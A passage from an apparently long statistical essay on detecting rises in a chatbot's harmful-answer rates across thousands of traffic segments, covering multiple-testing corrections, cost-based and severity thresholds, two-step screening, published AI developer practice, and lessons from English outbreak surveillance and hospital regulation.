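If missing a tripled rate is as bad as doing 90 checks, the company should lower its threshold to six failures, the level used without any correction. It would then have about 331 false alarms a week and spend 55 hours on them at ten minutes each. A company that follows Bonferroni and ignores a cell with eleven failures is acting as if a miss were less than a third as bad as doing one check. I doubt many safety teams would accept that if someone put it to them in these terms.

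The answer depends heavily on how many cells are failing, which the company has to estimate. If there were two tripled cells instead of 20, every figure in the last column would be ten times as high, and the company should stop at eight failures. M is also easy to overstate. A later test may still catch the rise, so the harm from a miss is usually the harm done by a delay.

Schultzberg defends Bonferroni by similarly comparing the consequences of each error. A false positive at Spotify leads a team to release a feature that does nothing, which wastes engineering work and damages trust in the experiments. He concludes that strict thresholds are right when false positives are worse than misses. For a company that monitors harm, a miss is usually worse because it leaves users exposed, while a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. The exception, as before, is an alarm that automatically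 withdraws a release.

Faster checks also justify a looser threshold. daily.dev's *Capacity Efficiency at Meta*, which summarizes an engineering post by Meta (2026), reports that AI agents have cut the time to investigate why software has become slower or less efficient from about ten hours of manual work to about 30 minutes. If missing a real failure is as bad as losing 900 hours of work, a ten-hour check is worthwhile when the probability of a real failure is above 1.1%, and a half-hour check when it is above 0.06%. Checks for harmful answers may not speed up as much, because people who speak the language still have to read the conversations.

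A company that can't estimate M can start from how much work it can handle. *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (2007) suggests that someone who can tolerate two false positives per experiment should set the expected number, the PFER, to two. This limit can stay the same when the number of tests changes.

### Separate thresholds for severe harms

The cost rule implies a different threshold for each kind of harm. Suppose that missing a rise in instructions for weapons is as bad as making 1,000 checks, and missing a rise in spam is as bad as making ten. If 1 cell in 1,000 has tripled, the company should investigate a weapons cell once it reaches four failures and a spam cell once it reaches eight. With 500 weapons cells, the threshold of four would produce about 71 false alarms a week, which a dedicated team could handle. Weighted testing makes a similar adjustment while keeping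 the overall error rate fixed.

One objection to setting thresholds by severity is that these costs are guesses, and every team has a reason to call its own category severe. Another is that a mild harm can be the first sign of a general fault. If models refuse most harms through one mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, an increase in spam could be an early warning of more serious failures, and a team with a high threshold for spam would miss it. Setting thresholds by severity also doesn't add data to a small cell.

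I would use a separate threshold for one or two of the worst categories and a common one for the rest. The company might not need a statistical threshold for the worst categories. The weapons category has about 1,000 flagged conversations a week, so a team could read them all.

### A loose screen, then confirmation

The company can also use a low threshold to find suspicious cells and investigate only those that new data confirm. Suppose it flags every cell with six or more failures and investigates those that have six or more again the next week. The table compares this with two alternatives that produce about the same number of false alarms.

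| Rule | Expected false alarms | Chance of detecting a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 failures in one week | 4.7 | 15% |
| 6 failures in each of two weeks | 5.5 | 31% |
| 13 failures over two weeks combined | 5.5 | 42% |

As in the search for unlisted segments, combining data from both weeks works better than using the second week only to confirm results from the first. A cell with five failures in the first week and ten in the second passes the combined test but fails the two-step test.

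The loose screen is more useful when the second step is too expensive to run on every cell. Suppose the company sends 200 difficult prompts to each flagged cell, the model normally fails 5% of them, and a fault that triples a cell's failure rate in real traffic also triples its failure rate on these prompts. The screen flags about 340 cells, so the second step takes 68,000 prompts, while testing the whole grid would take four million. After a Bonferroni correction for 340 tests, a cell needs 24 failed prompts to raise an alarm, and a cell whose failure rate has tripled has a 90% chance of reaching that number. The two steps together detect about half of the tripled rates, compared with 2% for Bonferroni on one week's traffic.

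That is a large gain, but it depends on the prompts triggering the fault. A bug that occurs only in a resumed session or on the wrong server would pass the screen and then fail to appear in the second step. The company should treat a failed confirmation as weak evidence when the prompts differ from real use.

The second step also needs human labels, or at least a different judge, because if the original judge caused the rise, using it to label new data would produce the same rise.

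### What AI developers disclose

A brief search in October 2026 found no AI developer that has published how it corrects for multiple tests when it monitors segments of its traffic. The search did not cover system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, so a description may exist there.

Anthropic does not mention a correction for multiple testing in either of its accounts. After the 2025 faults, it promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised more gradual releases and a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. These measures address the faults that the evaluations missed. They also add tests, and Anthropic does not say how many false alarms it expects from them.

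*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI looked into complaints about Codex, the company's programming agent. The team trained models to predict hourly user retention from features such as the Codex version, operating system, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. It found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and removed that hardware. It also traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo does not say how the team allowed for the number of comparisons, but the team did run separate evaluations on each type of hardware, which gives the hardware finding some independent support.

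The team found no single large problem, but it seems to have missed at least one small one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch says that a fault released on October 1, 2025 outlasted the investigation, and that he reported it in January 2026. He says it appeared only in release versions of the software and only on computers set up in certain ways. This is one user's account, but it describes the kind of segment that a search by hardware and subscription would not isolate.

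Meta has published more about monitoring at this scale, though for computing performance rather than harmful answers. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 time series, 40 times the number of cells in our grid, and can detect a performance loss as small as 0.005%. An older Facebook paper, *A Real-Time Framework for Detecting Efficiency Regressions in a Globally Distributed Codebase*, explains that such a system must be precise as well as sensitive, because thousands of false positives would otherwise overwhelm the engineers who fix the problems.

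The closest published method from an AI developer comes from Amazon. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test whether a change meant to make a model faster or cheaper to run has made it worse. They give the old and new versions the same questions and look only at those where one version is right and the other wrong. If the change did no harm, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either version.

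This makes small losses easier to detect. If two versions disagree on a tenth of the questions, about 690 questions are enough to detect a drop of three percentage points with 80% power. A drop like the one Anthropic found in April 2026 would therefore have been easy to detect once the set included the right evaluation.

Kübler and colleagues use several sets of questions, so they face the same choice as a company that tests both category totals and single cells. They run one test on all the questions pooled and another on the largest drop in any one set. For a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the p-value for the largest drop was 0.014. That could be a localized loss that doesn't show up in the pooled result, or it could be chance, since they tested 17 configurations without correcting for that number.

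Their method covers a handful of benchmarks before release, not thousands of segments of live traffic. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) is somewhat closer to live monitoring because its release check uses logs from an AI agent's users. The researchers measured false alarms by splitting the logs into halves with no real difference between them. A simple test on each turn of conversation raised at least one false alarm in 98% of splits, because turns from the same user are related and a few heavy users can shift a rate. The corrected check raised a false alarm in 4.5% of cases across seven metrics, but at current traffic it can detect only large declines.

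*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model providers rarely disclose their updates in detail or label each version. A company that builds on another developer's model may therefore detect a real rise in failures in one small segment and still be unable to tell whether the provider changed the model that week.

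## Ranking alarms when few can be investigated: hospital and outbreak surveillance

Public health agencies have monitored thousands of counts at once since the 1990s, and they have published much more about their methods than AI developers have. Their small teams can investigate only so many alarms, a limit that error rates don't reflect. One solution is to rank the results and investigate from the top down.

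Suppose the company's reviewers can check 20 cells a week, so they take the 20 with the smallest p-values from the grid's 20,000. This queue is always full, even when nothing is wrong. A threshold with an error guarantee instead fixes the error rate and lets the length of the queue vary. The next table shows roughly what the reviewers' queue would contain in an average week.

| Cells with a tripled rate | Real rises among the first 20 | False alarms among the first 20 |
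|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 100 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The length of the queue doesn't show reviewers which row they are in, but the failure counts can help. On a quiet grid, about 22 cells reach eight failures by chance. If the twentieth cell in the queue has eight failures, the list looks much like one that chance alone would produce. The company could print, next to the ranking, how many cells are expected to reach each count by chance.

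Ranking has the advantage of using all the reviewers' time. If only the Portuguese cell's rate has tripled, the cell has about a 25% chance of ranking in the first 20, compared with a 2% chance of raising an alarm under Bonferroni or BH.

Sometimes only a tiny share of alarms leads to further investigation. *Implementation and Initial Analysis of a Laboratory-Based Weekly Biosurveillance System* describes a French system that raised 5,915 alarms in less than three years, about 41 a week. After reviewing the alarms in weekly meetings, staff investigated 34 further and escalated 14 to alerts. They saw no reason to pursue the rest, though some of them may have been real.

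### The outbreak system for England and Wales

Laboratories in England and Wales report the infectious organisms they identify to a national database. Since the early 1990s, health officials have run an automated search of these reports every week to detect outbreaks. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, counted 3,303 types of organism in the database. Some average about a thousand cases a week, while others average one case in many years. Half never had more than one case in a week.

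The search is a backup for local investigators. Its main purpose is to find outbreaks spread so thinly across the country that they barely show up in any one area. For each organism, it works as follows:

1. Fit a regression to the weekly counts from the past five years, allowing for a trend and for the season. The model is quasi-Poisson, which means that the variance can be larger than the expected count.
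2. Give less weight to unusually high weeks in the past, because an old outbreak would otherwise raise the baseline and hide the next one.
3. Calculate an upper limit that the count should exceed in only 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak. This is the 0.995 quantile.
4. Calculate the exceedance score, which is (count − expected count) / (limit − expected count).
5. Flag every organism with a score of at least 1 and at least five cases in the past four weeks, and list the highest scores first.

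The system flagged about 20 organisms a week. Enki and colleagues argue that ranking them correctly, so that investigators look first at the most unusual, may matter more than meeting a nominal error rate.

The order depends on the score, though, and exceedance scores can rank cells differently from p-values. With μ as the expected count and s as its standard deviation, including any uncertainty about μ, the quasi-Poisson limit is

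μ × (1 + (2/3) × 2.58 × s/μ)^(3/2).

Here is the result for three counts from the chatbot example, assuming Poisson variation and a known baseline:

| | Expected | Limit | Observed | Exceedance score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic cell | 0.5 | 3.2 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.000014 |
| Portuguese cell | 2 | 6.6 | 11 | 2.0 | 0.000008 |
| All medical advice | 1,000 | 1,083 | 1,150 | 1.8 | 0.000002 |

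The two rankings are exactly opposite. Small counts have a longer upper tail, so they are more likely to reach twice the distance to the limit by chance. A company worried about small languages might welcome this preference for small cells, but it should choose that preference deliberately. Neither ranking accounts for how serious the harm is. The company could instead rank cells by the probability of a real rise multiplied by the harm from missing it, following the cost rule described earlier.

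### Fewer false alarms, and somewhat fewer outbreaks found

In a conference abstract, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) reported that the system raised too many false alarms (*An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*). They gave two main reasons. First, to allow for the season, the original algorithm used only the seven weeks around the same date in each earlier year, so it was fitted to about 35 past counts. Second, it gave less weight to any past week more than one standard deviation above expectation, but about 16% of ordinary weeks are that high if the variation is normal. Giving these weeks less weight made the counts look steadier than they were and set the limit too low.

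The revised versions used all weeks from the past five years and gave less weight only to weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations above expectation. They kept the 0.995 limit and the ranking. In the full paper, published in 2013 under the same title, Noufaily and colleagues found that the new system greatly reduced the number of alarms and in some cases increased sensitivity.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) later found that sensitivity fell slightly. Nobody knows when all the real outbreaks happened, because some go unnoticed, some are never investigated, and some investigations end without finding a cause. The researchers therefore split each organism's history into a baseline and a series of apparent outbreaks. They moved the outbreaks forward by a year, which kept their seasonal timing, and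 added them back to the baseline. They then knew where the outbreaks were and could test the old algorithm and two replacements on 959 organisms.

| | Original | Negative binomial | Quasi-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.63% | 0.76% | 0.87% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Share detected, weighted by size | 70.7% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 83% | 81% |

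(The paper's conclusion swaps the false positive rates of the two replacements.)

All three false positive rates are above the 0.5% that the limit was meant to allow. If all 959 organisms were tested every week, the original algorithm would raise about 16 false alarms a week and the replacements seven or eight. But the replacements missed a few more outbreaks, and they took over 2.4 weeks on average to detect outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more, compared with 1.3 weeks for the original.

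Enki and colleagues considered this a good trade-off, and the health agency adopted the negative binomial version. A company that can check alarms faster or faces more serious harms might decide otherwise. The choice of algorithm can matter far more than it did here. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) tested 21 algorithms on simulated data in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* and found false positive rates from 0.7% to 59.9%.

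The test has two weaknesses. The researchers separated outbreaks from the baseline with a method similar to the algorithms they were testing, which might make all three look better than they are. They also used only national totals, and they acknowledge that such a system will often miss an outbreak confined to a village or town. Similarly, a chatbot failure confined to one user segment can disappear in the category total.

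### How England's hospital regulator screened its data

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, had to compare death rates, infections, waiting times and survey answers. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe how the commission and its predecessor converted them all to Z-scores. A Z-score is the difference between a hospital's result and the standard, divided by the standard error expected if the hospital meets the standard. For counts, they recommend taking square roots first:

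Z = 2 × (√observed − √expected).

Ten failures in the Portuguese cell would have a Z-score of 3.5.

Hospitals often differ by more than chance predicts, for example because one treats sicker patients and the adjustment for this is incomplete. Chance variation is small in a large hospital, so even a minor difference like this can produce an extreme Z-score. The regulator therefore estimated the extra variation from the hospitals' own scores, much like an empirical null. It first Winsorized the scores, which means setting the most extreme ones at each end, for example the top and bottom 10%, to the value at a fixed percentile. This kept the hospitals it was trying to catch from inflating the estimate.

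Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend adding the extra variance to the chance variance. With a standard error of s and extra variance τ², the adjusted score is

(result − standard) / √(s² + τ²).

Suppose failure counts in each harm category normally vary by 5% from week to week for reasons unrelated to faults. For 1,150 medical advice failures with 1,000 expected, the score without square roots would be 4.7 before adjusting for this variation and 2.5 after. The adjustment makes almost no difference for a single cell with two expected failures, because chance alone makes that count vary by much more than 5%.

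Like an empirical null, this allowance can hide a widespread problem. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that real differences in the quality of care may cause some of the extra variation.

### Random inspections and 200,000 charts

The regulator used combined Z-scores to help decide where to send inspectors. Hospitals and other health organizations declared whether they met a set of standards, and the regulator checked these declarations against its data. In 2007–08, it had more than 1,700 data items from 35 sources. It inspected the 10% of organizations that looked most likely to have undeclared problems, plus a random sample of the others.

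The random inspections provided a baseline for judging the ranking. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group, so the ranking roughly doubled the chance of finding a problem. When random inspections found problems that the data had not revealed, the regulator used those cases to choose better data for the next round.

The regulator also ran continuous CUSUM charts of deaths. With about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 acute trusts (hospital organizations), there could be around 200,000 charts at once. Spiegelhalter and colleagues preferred to convert the charts to p-values and control the FDR. But the resulting threshold changed with the data, which was hard to justify to a general audience. Keeping the share of alarms that were false below 10% usually led to a p-value threshold near 0.001, so the regulator adopted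 that as a fixed threshold.

A fixed threshold no longer guarantees a given FDR. If there were 200,000 independent tests, a threshold of 0.001 could produce up to 200 false alerts each time. The system raised only about 30 alerts a quarter, partly because the regulator merged groups with few patients, so the number of charts that could raise an alert was probably far below 200,000. If the number of active charts or the share with real problems changed, the share of alerts that were false would change.

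Staff checked each alert for data errors before contacting the hospital. They pursued 42 of the 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. In 2009–10, about 30% of the mortality alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

Detecting a problem did not ensure a quick response. Mid Staffordshire, a trust that later became a national scandal, began triggering alerts in mid-2007, but its managers repeatedly blamed them on errors in how the trust recorded patients' conditions. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organizational failures.

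### Intelligent Monitoring compared with inspections

In 2013, the Care Quality Commission introduced a simpler tool called Intelligent Monitoring. It used about 150 indicators, mostly scored with Winsorized Z-scores. Each indicator received 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A trust's overall score was its total as a percentage of the maximum possible, and the commission used it to place the trust in one of six risk bands.

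Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections of 90 trusts. Large teams of specialists had rated each trust Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The researchers paired each rating with the most recent score published before the inspection, on average 77 days earlier.

| Group | Inspections | Rated Requires improvement or Inadequate |
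|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (bands 1–3) | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Lower risk (bands 4–6) | 53 | 43 (81%) |

The tool could not identify trusts with poor care by this definition. But inspectors gave one of the two lower ratings in about 80% of inspections, so even an accurate ranking could have saved few visits.

The results for the worst trusts are less clear. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band (22%) as Inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool cannot be used to set priorities because it missed more than half of the Inadequate trusts. That is a fair practical judgement, but 13 Inadequate trusts are too few to rule out a modest ability to predict the worst care.

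The study shows a problem that FDR control cannot solve, although it does not test FDR control directly, since Griffiths and colleagues do not report that the tool used it. A statistical test can show that an indicator is unusually high, but this can happen in a hospital with good care. After the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered more than 200 of his patients, a pilot study of death rates among doctors' patients found many other doctors with apparently high rates. These turned out to have innocent explanations, such as caring for elderly people in care homes.

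*Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016), which draws on interviews with 15 people closely involved in health regulation, gives several reasons why the regulator's statistical systems disappointed. Most of the data covered whole trusts, so good results in one department could hide bad ones in another. The data often arrived months late. Scores compared hospitals with the average, so a hospital with long waiting lists looked excellent if other hospitals had longer ones. Intelligent Monitoring also gave staff flu vaccination the same weight as serious errors that should never happen, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

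Griffiths and colleagues add that the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, or that inspectors and indicators may have measured different things. The earlier system had better results, which suggests that ranking hospitals can work, but it compared specific standards with selected data rather than predicting one overall rating.

### Applying these methods to a chatbot

The chatbot company also needs to rank thousands of counts of very different sizes and allow for variation beyond chance. But it has much less history to use as a baseline, because a new version of the chatbot or its judge can change every cell's failure rate in a day. The outbreak system can use five years of data because most organisms stay the same for decades, even if laboratories get better at detecting them.

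Suppose the company has only four weeks of data since a release, and those weeks happen to give the correct average of two failures for the Portuguese cell. The outbreak system's formula allows for the uncertainty in this estimate, which raises the limit from 6.6 to 7.2. An alarm then requires eight failures instead of seven, and the chance of detecting a tripled rate falls from 39% to 26%.

The company can check an alarm faster than a hospital regulator can, because the conversations behind it still exist and reviewers don't have to wait months for an inspection. But the reviewers may be less independent than hospital inspectors, especially if they see the judge's verdicts. They also need more than the flagged conversations to establish that a failure rate has risen.

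Random checks are harder to copy because failing cells are rare. If 100 of the 20,000 cells are failing, checking five random cells a week would find one failing cell about every 40 weeks. The company would learn more by sampling cells just below the cutoff. With the cutoff at nine failures, about 22% of the cells with seven or eight failures would be failing, so checking five of them at random each week would find about one failing cell a week. That would help the company estimate how many failing cells its reviewers are missing.

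The test with shifted outbreaks is easier to adapt. The company could add failures from an earlier incident to the counts of randomly chosen cells and see how many of those cells reach the queue. If it tripled the rate in one otherwise ordinary cell on a quiet grid, that cell should reach a queue of 20 about a quarter of the time. This would test only the ranking. To test the judge too, the company would have to insert conversations with known failures before the judge screens them.
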